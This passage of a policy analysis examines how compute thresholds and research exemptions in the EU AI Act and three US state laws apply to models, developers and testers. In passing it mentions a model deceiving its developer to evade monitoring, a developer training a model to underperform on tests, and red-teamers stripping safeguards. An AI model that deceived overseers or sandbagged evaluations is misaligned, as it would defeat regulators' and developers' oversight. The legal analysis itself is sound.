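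Meszaros and colleagues give hypothetical examples closer to that situation. In one, a developer splits a diagnostic product into three systems, gets approval to test one on patients, and keeps the other two in the laboratory, where they benefit from the data without approval. In another, a Belgian company trains a model at home and has an Indian firm test it on patients in India. Meszaros and colleagues expect such schemes to fail because the Act applies to any system that affects people in the EU, wherever it runs. This seems right for the split product, but the Indian patients are not in the EU, so the Act would protect nobody until the company brought the product to Europe.

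A strict definition of scientific research would make evasion harder and would also exclude more university projects that have an industrial partner, which some public funders require. Data-protection regulators have recently tried to define the term for their own law. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) describes new guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which list six factors:

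- a methodical approach
- ethical standards
- verifiable results that are open to scrutiny
- independent researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge
- a new contribution

Work that meets all six criteria is presumed to be scientific, and a commercial interest does not disqualify it. If courts applied this list to the AI Act, a company that kept its findings secret would find it harder to claim the research exemption, as Yew and colleagues would want. The list would not settle what "sole purpose" means in the Act, because the GDPR has no such requirement.

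The European Commission acknowledged in late 2025 that it needed to issue guidelines on both exemptions. Its Interoperable Europe website reported in January 2026 that stakeholders had asked for more detail on them. The guidelines do not appear to have come out yet. Until they do, common research activities stand roughly as follows.

| What the researcher does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
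| Trains and studies a model in-house, only for science | Exempt |
| Publishes a paper without code, parameters or a demonstration | Exempt, since nobody else receives a system or model |
| Releases the parameters of a small, narrow model | Very probably no provider's duties |
| Releases an open general-purpose model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP | Probably a provider, with copyright policy and training summary |
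| Puts a demonstration in a high-risk field online | Unclear; may be a provider of a high-risk system |
| Uses a commercial tool only for research | Not exempt, but at most a deployer |
| Runs a diagnostic prototype on live hospital data without showing results | Unclear; may need approval as real-world testing |
| Uses a prototype in patient care | Not exempt |

### Universities under the state laws

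Of the three states, only New York has an exemption for academics. The RAISE Act exempts qualifying research at accredited New York colleges and universities. Read literally, the exemption leaves out a university in Boston or Oxford, a non-profit laboratory in Manhattan and a researcher working alone.

These omissions would rarely matter if the law reached only people who paid for a training run of 10^26 operations, since no ordinary research grant would cover one. They would matter more to anyone who modifies a frontier model if New York's law turned out to count the original developer's compute as well as their own.

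The Illinois Act may treat public and private universities differently. Its definition of a person covers nongovernmental organisations, such as the private University of Chicago, but the University of Illinois is a state institution and could argue that it falls outside the definition. There is no sign that the legislature intended this difference.

### What "deploy" leaves out

California requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. In the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is "developing or evaluating the frontier model". A company can therefore send an unreleased model to outside testers without first publishing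 a report.

California's *primary* purpose test is easier to meet than the EU's *sole* purpose test, so the exclusion still applies if a tester also gets a journal article out of the work. But the evaluation must be of the model itself. A company that lent an unreleased model to economists studying how people bargain would be deploying it under California law. Illinois includes research in its version of the exclusion, so the same loan would probably not be deployment there.

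The exclusion relieves the company that hands over the model, but the tester's own status depends on the definition of a frontier developer. Under the cumulative reading of SB 53, a tester could become a frontier developer by retraining the model, for example to find out how easily a malicious user could remove its safeguards.

Even then, the tester would have to produce a transparency report only after deploying the altered model. Returning the model to its original developer, or giving it to a second group to check the result, looks like sharing for evaluation. Posting the parameters online would be much harder to defend as evaluation, because anyone could download them for any purpose.

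Under SB 53, a tester who counted as a frontier developer would also have to report critical safety incidents. These can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but the law sensibly exempts deception that happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. The other listed incidents all involve actual harm, such as death or injury, which a contained experiment should not cause.

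### The line for biological models

Executive Order 14110, which set the American threshold of 10^26 operations, also set a much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. Start-ups, non-profits and well-funded university groups can afford a training run of that size.

EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, exceeded the threshold about tenfold while the order was in force. It announced the protein model ESM3 in June 2024 and reported that training the largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released the genome model Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Its largest version has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on some 9.3 trillion letters of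 DNA. By the European Commission's rule of thumb, training took 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 22 times the old threshold. The estimate is rough because Evo 2 is not built like an ordinary language model.

The biological threshold would have covered both developers by design. The drafters set it a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. It is less clear that the threshold would have identified the dangerous models. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, and a count of operations doesn't reflect that precaution.

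The later laws described here have no equivalent. Evo 2's training compute was about one forty-fifth of the states' 10^26 threshold, and a model trained only on genomes would be unlikely to meet California's requirement of a broad data set and general output. Evo 2 would presumably fall outside the EU's 10^23 criterion as well, since it generates DNA sequences rather than language or pictures.

### Testers without an invitation

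A tester who has no agreement with the company also faces older laws. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid users to get around safeguards or produce harmful material, which safety testers try to do. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. The ruling helps a tester with an ordinary account, but it is less help to one who opens a second account after the company has closed the first.

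In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women. Companies can also still sue researchers under the Act or for breach of contract. Researchers also risk violating section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which prohibits breaking technical locks that protect copyrighted works, including software.

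*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. It also proposes protecting researchers from account suspensions, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vet them. Without this second protection, a company could cut off a researcher's access partway through a study even if it never sued.

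In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined a separate request to exempt research on bias and other harmful AI output from section 1201. The Office accepted that researchers faced obstacles, but found that these came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, through terms of use and account suspensions. An exemption would not have removed those obstacles. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next round is due in 2027.

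The new state laws do little to protect outside researchers. The Illinois whistleblower rules cover only a developer's own employees, so they don't protect a graduate student at another institution. SB 53's definitions do not include the safe harbours that Bommasani and colleagues favoured. Researchers who test a company's system without an invitation still depend largely on that company's policy.

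### Volunteers and registered auditors

Laws that require audits raise the question of whether an academic or volunteer tester counts as an auditor. The Illinois Act requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor, so it is fairly clear that someone who tests a model without being hired does not have an auditor's duties.

AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors, who would have to enrol and pay a fee before carrying out the audits it covers. An accounting firm could easily meet these requirements, but they might deter a volunteer. If the bill covers only audits that another statute requires, unsolicited testing needs no registration. A definition that included any assessment of someone else's model would cover much academic AI research. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have affected volunteers less. It would have let the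 state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers' models, so it concerned only organisations that sought that role.

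## How many models and companies cross the lines

How often a compute threshold catches developers it was not aimed at depends partly on how many developers are above it. The fullest public counts come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of several thousand AI models. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly known models that it thought had been trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It believed another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule out that they had reached it.

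Its staff searched the recent releases of companies known to have enough hardware, the models that scored highest on common tests, and the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face. They counted each base model once and ignored fine-tuned versions. The list therefore shows which companies carried out very large training runs and leaves out companies such as Cursor that modify existing models.

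| Developer | Models on the list | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (still in training) |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
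| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Twelve companies trained the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. No university is on the list. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is the most like the film studio in the earlier table, because its main business has nothing to do with AI. The EU's duties apply only to models on the EU market, so some of the twelve companies may have no duties there.

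No model from Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, Huawei or Aramco has an estimate above 2.1 × 10^25. A threshold slightly more than twice as high would have excluded all five companies, so the number covered is quite sensitive to where the threshold is set.

Far more models are above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 as of May 2025. About half were too obscure for Epoch AI's list of notable models, which requires things like heavy use, many citations or a record test score. The European Commission's criterion could cover more or fewer models than this, because some of the 324 are probably too narrow to be general-purpose and Epoch AI probably missed many small models.

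### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, and Epoch AI lists them because the models performed well and their developers had enough hardware for a training run of that size.

When a developer publishes the size of its model and training data, the institute estimates training compute by multiplication, much as the European Commission's formula does. For GPT-4, it used the hardware and the length of the training run. For Mistral Large, it divided the reported cost of training by the price a cloud company charged for processors.

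Inflection-2.5 is on the list because it outperformed Inflection-2, which had taken 10^25 FLOP, and the institute assumed that it had taken at least as much. However, its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. Its estimate is the median across tests. Epoch AI checked the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the curve-fitting in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

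An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. In the check, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the model was trained with 7.9 × 10^24. The estimate for a Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was 2.0 × 10^25. No model above the threshold was estimated to be below it, which suggests that the method tends to overcount at this threshold, though the check covered only a handful of models. The bias would probably be worse for newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get a higher score from the same compute.

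Epoch AI treats a "speculative" figure in the wider database as accurate only within a factor of 30. A model with a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP could therefore be below the EU's 10^25 threshold or at 30 times the states' threshold.

It may become harder for outsiders to count the models and companies that cross the lines, because frontier laboratories are disclosing less, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Regulators are not much better placed to check, since existing compute rules depend on figures that developers report themselves (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

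### Who is above 10^26 FLOP

The first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The only other one on the mid-2025 list is Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI thought its true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Anthropic may not have crossed the line with that model.

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major labs to cross soon. Three companies are named in the published evidence, and only xAI's position is clear.

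Google and Meta very probably belong with them by now. Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and that a training run uses 20% to 60% of this capacity. At 40%, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. It also tracks the computing power of five leading developers, including Google and Meta.

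An estimated three to five American companies, and perhaps one or two Chinese companies, have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. All five possible American companies have group revenues in the billions of dollars, so the $500 million test in the state laws excludes none of them. The lighter duties for frontier developers with less revenue may not apply to anyone yet. The Illinois definitions could cover a small non-profit above the compute threshold, but these counts include none.

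The worry about California's law was that a start-up could become a frontier developer by spending $700 to fine-tune a model that someone else had trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest downloadable model on the mid-2025 list was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25. Even if California counted Meta's compute, a start-up that fine-tuned this model would have to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold, which would cost roughly $43 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. A newer open-weight model may have crossed 10^26, but until one did, no start-up could have become a frontier developer this cheaply.

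### The forecast for 2030

The "couple hundred" models that Maldonado cited against the 10^26 threshold come from Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast. The forecast first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year by multiplying expected spending on hardware by the computing each dollar buys and by the length of the run, which starts at 100 days.

The institute then assumes that smaller training runs will be distributed below the largest one as they have been since 2010, with a few models using nearly as much compute as the leader and many using far less. The number of notable models released each year, which has been growing by about 18% annually, comes from another projection. The institute draws that many models at random from the distribution and counts how many are above the threshold. Its scenarios differ in how much companies spend, how many models they release and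 how closely rivals follow the leader.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The totals are cumulative, so a model released in 2025 still counts in 2030. They are also rough, because choosing a different past year as the pattern for smaller runs can change the count by up to a factor of two. The institute first assumed higher spending for 2030, but lowered that assumption after finding that the AI industry would then need an implausible amount of electricity.

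The largest known runs have grown more slowly than the median scenario assumed. At the scenario's rate of 4.6-fold a year, starting from Grok 3, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. At that date Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a tenth as large.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to an expensive run. If so, the forecast's link between hardware spending and the size of the largest run has weakened. Spending could keep rising while the largest run stayed near 5 × 10^26. In that case 10^26 would remain close to the frontier, and only a few models a year would cross it.

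A company may also have trained a much larger model without announcing it. The forecast covers only publicly known models, so it could miss a company that already has duties under the state laws, which apply from the start of a large enough training run.

#### From models to companies

Epoch AI forecast the number of models and suggested forecasting the number of developers too. The number of developers matters because most of the burden falls on each company rather than each model. A large frontier developer writes one safety framework however many models it trains, although it must produce a transparency report for each new one.

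The 235 models could come from about 85 companies or about 14, depending on how many models each company trains. The mid-2025 list has about 2.75 models per company, which would mean about 85 companies. But that ratio rises as established developers keep releasing models. OpenAI trained eight of the listed models in a little over two years. If every company kept up that pace from 2025 to the end of 2029, about 14 companies could account for all 235.

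The lower figure seems more plausible unless many new companies start training at this scale. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already account for more than half of the models above 10^25, and models above 10^26 are even more concentrated among the richest developers. A regulator in 2030 might then receive hundreds of model reports from perhaps fifteen or twenty companies. That would strain a small office, but the rules would cover few small firms.

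### A fixed line under a rising frontier

A compute threshold fixed in a statute covers more of the field as training runs grow. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a fifth of the largest run after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is fourfold to sixfold a year, which puts the two-year figure between a sixteenth and a thirty-sixth.

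Regulators could instead define the line as a share of the largest training run. The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and assumes fivefold growth, though the largest known runs have not grown that fast lately. Its last column shows where a line at 10% of the largest run would fall.

| Years from the start | Largest run (FLOP) | 10^25 as a share of it | 10^26 as a share of it | Line at 10% of it (FLOP) |
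|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 2% | 20% | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 0.4% | 4% | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 0.016% | 0.16% | 6.25 × 10^27 |

A 10% rule would start with a lower line than the state laws, so it would cover more models until the largest run passed 10^27 FLOP. After that it would cover fewer, and the gap would widen quickly. Epoch AI found that in a typical past year three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and its median scenario has 11 such models in 2030. If the rule dropped older models, a regulator would be following about a dozen models in 2030, compared with 235 under a fixed line.

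A line set relative to the largest training run can also jump when a single company trains a larger model. Before Grok 3, the highest estimate on the list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a 10% line would have been at 5 × 10^24. Grok 3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 in a day. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both estimated at 3.8 × 10^25, would have dropped out of scope although neither model had changed. Companies also could not tell whether they were in scope without knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer may never publish.

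### Anthropic's draft bill and "most of Silicon Valley"

These counts became part of a political argument in October 2026. Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation.

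The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the draft in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which reproduces part of the post, reports that the draft treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models.

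Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. The largest known training run used about 50 times as much compute, and twelve companies had passed the threshold by mid-2025. Seven of them were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), so a federal law that used only this threshold would already have covered some companies well behind the leaders.

Whether start-ups will eventually cross the 10^25 FLOP line is harder to assess. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of that size cost $7 million. If the cost keeps halving every two years, it will fall below $1 million by 2030, which many start-ups could afford. They could also get the hardware, since the run needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days and Epoch AI believes that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories.

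But most companies that can afford to train a general-purpose model from scratch have no reason to. Most software start-ups build on models that others have trained, and a firm making accounting software would gain little from spending $1 million on a model worse than one it can rent or download. Cheaper computing could bring dozens of new companies over the 10^25 threshold by 2030, a real increase but still a small share of Silicon Valley's companies.

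#### The tests for revenue and research spending

Sacks's claim also depends on whether compute is the draft's only test. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, traces the bill to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover a company only if it trained very large models and also had either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The summary mentions these financial tests when describing the framework but not when describing the bill.

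There is some reason to expect them in the draft as well. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, said that the bill closely matched the framework, though he thought the bill was weaker in places.

If the draft includes the financial tests, the claim is false for nearly every start-up. A company with $20 million in revenue and a research budget of $50 million would be exempt even if it trained a model using 10^27 FLOP. Of the twelve companies with models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, the tests would probably exempt Inflection and Zhipu, and possibly Mistral and Aramco.

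The framework's tests also handle two hypothetical cases better than the state laws do. They would probably exempt the film studio with the rich parent company, because the studio earns nothing from AI. They would cover the investor-funded laboratory once its research spending passed $1 billion. People would still dispute what counts as revenue from AI. Nvidia, for example, earns most of its money from chips that other companies use for AI.

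#### The replies to the draft

Few of the draft's other critics shared Sacks's concern. Most of those whose reactions the blogger thezvi collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* thought the draft was too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways, including the power to write new rules and shut models down in an emergency. Others objected that it would override state laws.

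A few days later, Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, responded to what he saw as the four main criticisms of the draft. thezvi quotes the response at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino defended the draft on state laws, on the government's power to block a model and on whether Anthropic had updated its proposals after the summer's security incidents. He also discussed "risk thresholds", by which he meant how much harm a model must threaten before the government can act. He did not list the compute threshold as a criticism.

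Sacks would have a much stronger case if the draft had no financial test and counted the original model's compute when a company fine-tunes it. No open-weight model on the mid-2025 list would have put a fine-tuner over a 10^26 FLOP threshold, but several would have at 10^25, including Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Under such a rule with the lower threshold, a five-person start-up could become a frontier developer by spending a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning, even if computing got no cheaper.

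## How well training compute and capability tests identify dangerous models

A count of models above a threshold matters only if those models are more dangerous than the ones below it. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with danger closely enough to serve as a first filter. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and danger changes too quickly for any fixed number to work. Both papers came out before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the first of the "reasoning" models, which became much more capable with little extra training.

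### Compute as a first filter

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so the law can require precautions during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft. These precautions would come too late if coverage depended on tests of the finished model. Cloud companies can also check the compute figure, because they know how much computing a customer rented without seeing the customer's data or design.

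A developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model, if the design and training method stay the same. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a published test without removing the ability the test is meant to detect. Better training methods reduce the compute a model needs, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

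They also argue that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and easier to reverse the duties attached to it should be. Notifying the regulator and testing the model fit this principle, but lasting safeguards don't. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, although having many users doesn't make a platform harmful.

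When regulators use compute as a filter, capable models below the threshold weaken Heim and Koessler's case more than harmless models above it. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to notify the regulator and run some tests, after which the regulator can drop the remaining duties, but nobody examines a dangerous model below it. This assumes that harmless models can be released from those duties, which the EU allows and the three state laws do not.

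### Hooker's objections

Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, scores well above Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of downloadable models, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

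These comparisons sort models by parameters, whereas legal thresholds are set in operations, which also depend on the amount of training data. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. The European Commission's formula gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The better model still used less compute, which supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts do. No legal threshold separates these two models, because both are above 10^23 and below 10^25 FLOP.

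Some of her other examples are of thresholds that cover too many models. A model needs more compute for each language it learns, so a developer serving many languages reaches a threshold sooner than one serving only English speakers. Safety training doesn't change whether a threshold covers a model, although a model trained to refuse dangerous requests poses less risk than an otherwise identical one without that training.

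Hooker's best example of a model that crossed a compute threshold with little sign of extra danger is xTrimoPGLM, a protein model. Its training used six times the Biden order's biological threshold of 10^23 operations, yet she saw no clear difference in risk between models like it and earlier ones, though this was her judgement rather than the result of a safety test. Heim and Koessler were also unsure whether the biological threshold made sense, because data quality matters more for specialised biology tools and there is little research on how these tools' compute relates to their abilities.

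The threshold could also easily miss models that work with biological sequences, because it applied only to models trained *primarily* on them. A developer could keep biological sequence data below half of the total and face the general threshold of 10^26 instead. Galactica-120B, a model trained on scientific material, could work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as biological.

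Most of the evidence that general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP are harmless comes from their developers. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that some companies with models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP had reported finding no dangerous capabilities. They thought governments might want to check such reports, which is a reason for regulation to cover the models.

### Less compute for the same ability

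Better methods and cleaner data let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take 10^25 a little over three years later. At Heim and Koessler's prices, with computing also getting cheaper, the cost would fall from $70 million to about $2 million. A developer could match the 2024 model without crossing the states' threshold.

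Lowering the threshold at the same pace would close this gap, but it would also bring in start-ups and universities that can afford the smaller run. Heim and Koessler therefore think efficiency could justify either raising or lowering the threshold. They add that a given level of ability may become less dangerous as defences improve. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once companies have used similar models to fix them.

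A fixed compute threshold can capture too many models and still miss capable ones. As the largest training runs grow, more models cross the threshold without being at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Meanwhile, efficient developers match earlier frontier models with training runs below the threshold.

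### Reinforcement learning

A total of training compute treats every operation as equal. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a 2025 essay written jointly with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, argues that operations spent on reasoning training add far more ability than operations spent on pretraining. Google has an interest in how compute thresholds are set, since it had trained six of the 33 models that Epoch AI estimated were above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

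| Model | Compute for reasoning training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1-high | Probably under 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, then o1-high | Probably under 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining | MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 50% | 95% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | About a fifth of the base model's pretraining | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 10% | 71% |

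The OpenAI comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and because o1 also spends more compute on each answer. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI did build o1 on GPT-4o, a tenth more compute would bring it to about 4.2 × 10^25. Both figures are above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and below the states' 10^26, so the legal position would hardly have changed. This would be a gap in the state laws, because a large jump in ability would have brought the model hardly any closer to their threshold.

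R1-Zero is a capable model that probably falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. The Commission's formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for this, and reinforcement learning brings the total to about 4 × 10^24. The formula is only approximate for models that use some of their parameters at a time, but the true total would have to be 2.5 times higher to reach the threshold. Skill at competition mathematics is not dangerous in itself, so R1-Zero shows only that a compute threshold can miss a capable model.

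The gap may shrink as companies use more compute for this kind of training. Epoch AI wrote that reasoning compute had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If reasoning compute starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal. Further increases would then add substantially to the total that the laws count, so developers could no longer get large gains in ability from a small addition to their compute.

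Epoch AI also concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released about six months earlier. A legal threshold set between the two would have covered the older, generally weaker model and missed the newer one.

### Distillation and the state laws

DistilBERT, a small "student" model distilled from a larger "teacher" in 2019, kept 97% of the teacher's ability and took 3% of the compute to train. At the same proportion, a student of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would need only 6 × 10^24, which is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the states' threshold. The proportion may not hold for today's much larger models, but Meta did use distillation to make the smaller models in its Llama 4 family.

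Rules differ on whether to count the compute a teacher model uses to generate synthetic training data. The Biden order left it out, but the AI Act includes it. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pretraining compute. The EU's count would not include the much larger amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, even though phi-4 depended on it.

The distillation clause in New York's original RAISE Act would have closed this gap, but it risked covering harmless models too. A student model trained only to sort customer emails isn't dangerous just because its teacher is. California's language, which according to Maldonado replaced the clause, doesn't mention distillation.

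California's SB 53 counts the compute used to modify a "preceding foundation model". In distillation, the student model usually has its own parameters, and training it leaves the teacher model unchanged, so on the most natural reading, distillation does not modify the teacher. The wording better fits pruning, in which the developer makes a small model by deleting parameters from a large one. A court could still treat a student trained on a frontier model's answers as a modification of that model, because SB 53 does not settle the question.

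The gap matters more when an outsider trains a student on answers collected from someone else's model than when a laboratory distils its own. The outsider may never come near 10^26 operations, in which case it has no duties under any of the three laws. The laboratory is already a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, although it need not publish a transparency report for the student if the student is not a frontier model.

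### Compute spent after training

Users can also get better results from a finished model by spending more compute on its answers, either by letting it reason for longer or by asking for many answers and keeping the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts this extra computing among the main threats to training thresholds. Connecting a model to tools can also improve its results. OpenAI's o3 did much better on a test with tools than without, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model far better at programming by giving it access to software and databases.

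Training-compute thresholds miss this computing because it doesn't change the training total. Changing who must comply is unlikely to fix this easily, since the person using the compute is often a customer. Hooker gives the example of someone who supplies a model with sensitive biological data in a long prompt. Under the compute thresholds, this creates no new duties for the model's developer or the customer. If regulators instead added up every customer's use, the total would grow with a model's popularity, so a widely used homework assistant could cross the threshold.

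Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models that cost most to train, and it thinks regulators could use training compute to decide which models to examine. Heim and Koessler's position is close to this, but they expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, while Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the link had already been weakening.

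### The EU's capability threshold

The AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has such capabilities.

Heim and Koessler read this definition as one that changes as models advance, because legislators who wanted to fix the standard at a particular date would have named the date. Even if it were measured perfectly, the definition could capture harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The most advanced model in the world always meets it, whether or not that model can do anything harmful. An older model that could help someone make a weapon would stop meeting it once newer models were far enough ahead, even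 though the older model could still give the same help.

The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, according to the text of the Act reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that this panel of 60 independent experts is now in place. The Commission judges the model by criteria in an annex to the Act, including its size, training data, abilities and number of users. Another criterion is high impact on the market, which is presumed if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

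The Commission could close some of the gaps in the compute threshold by designating models that fall below it. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, describes a developer that uses less than 10^25 FLOP to train a student model nearly as capable as its teacher. The firm warns that the model may still be covered because the EU AI Act also allows other evidence of high-impact capabilities, such as benchmarks. But the Commission has to notice the model first, so designation is slower and less certain than a threshold that applies automatically.

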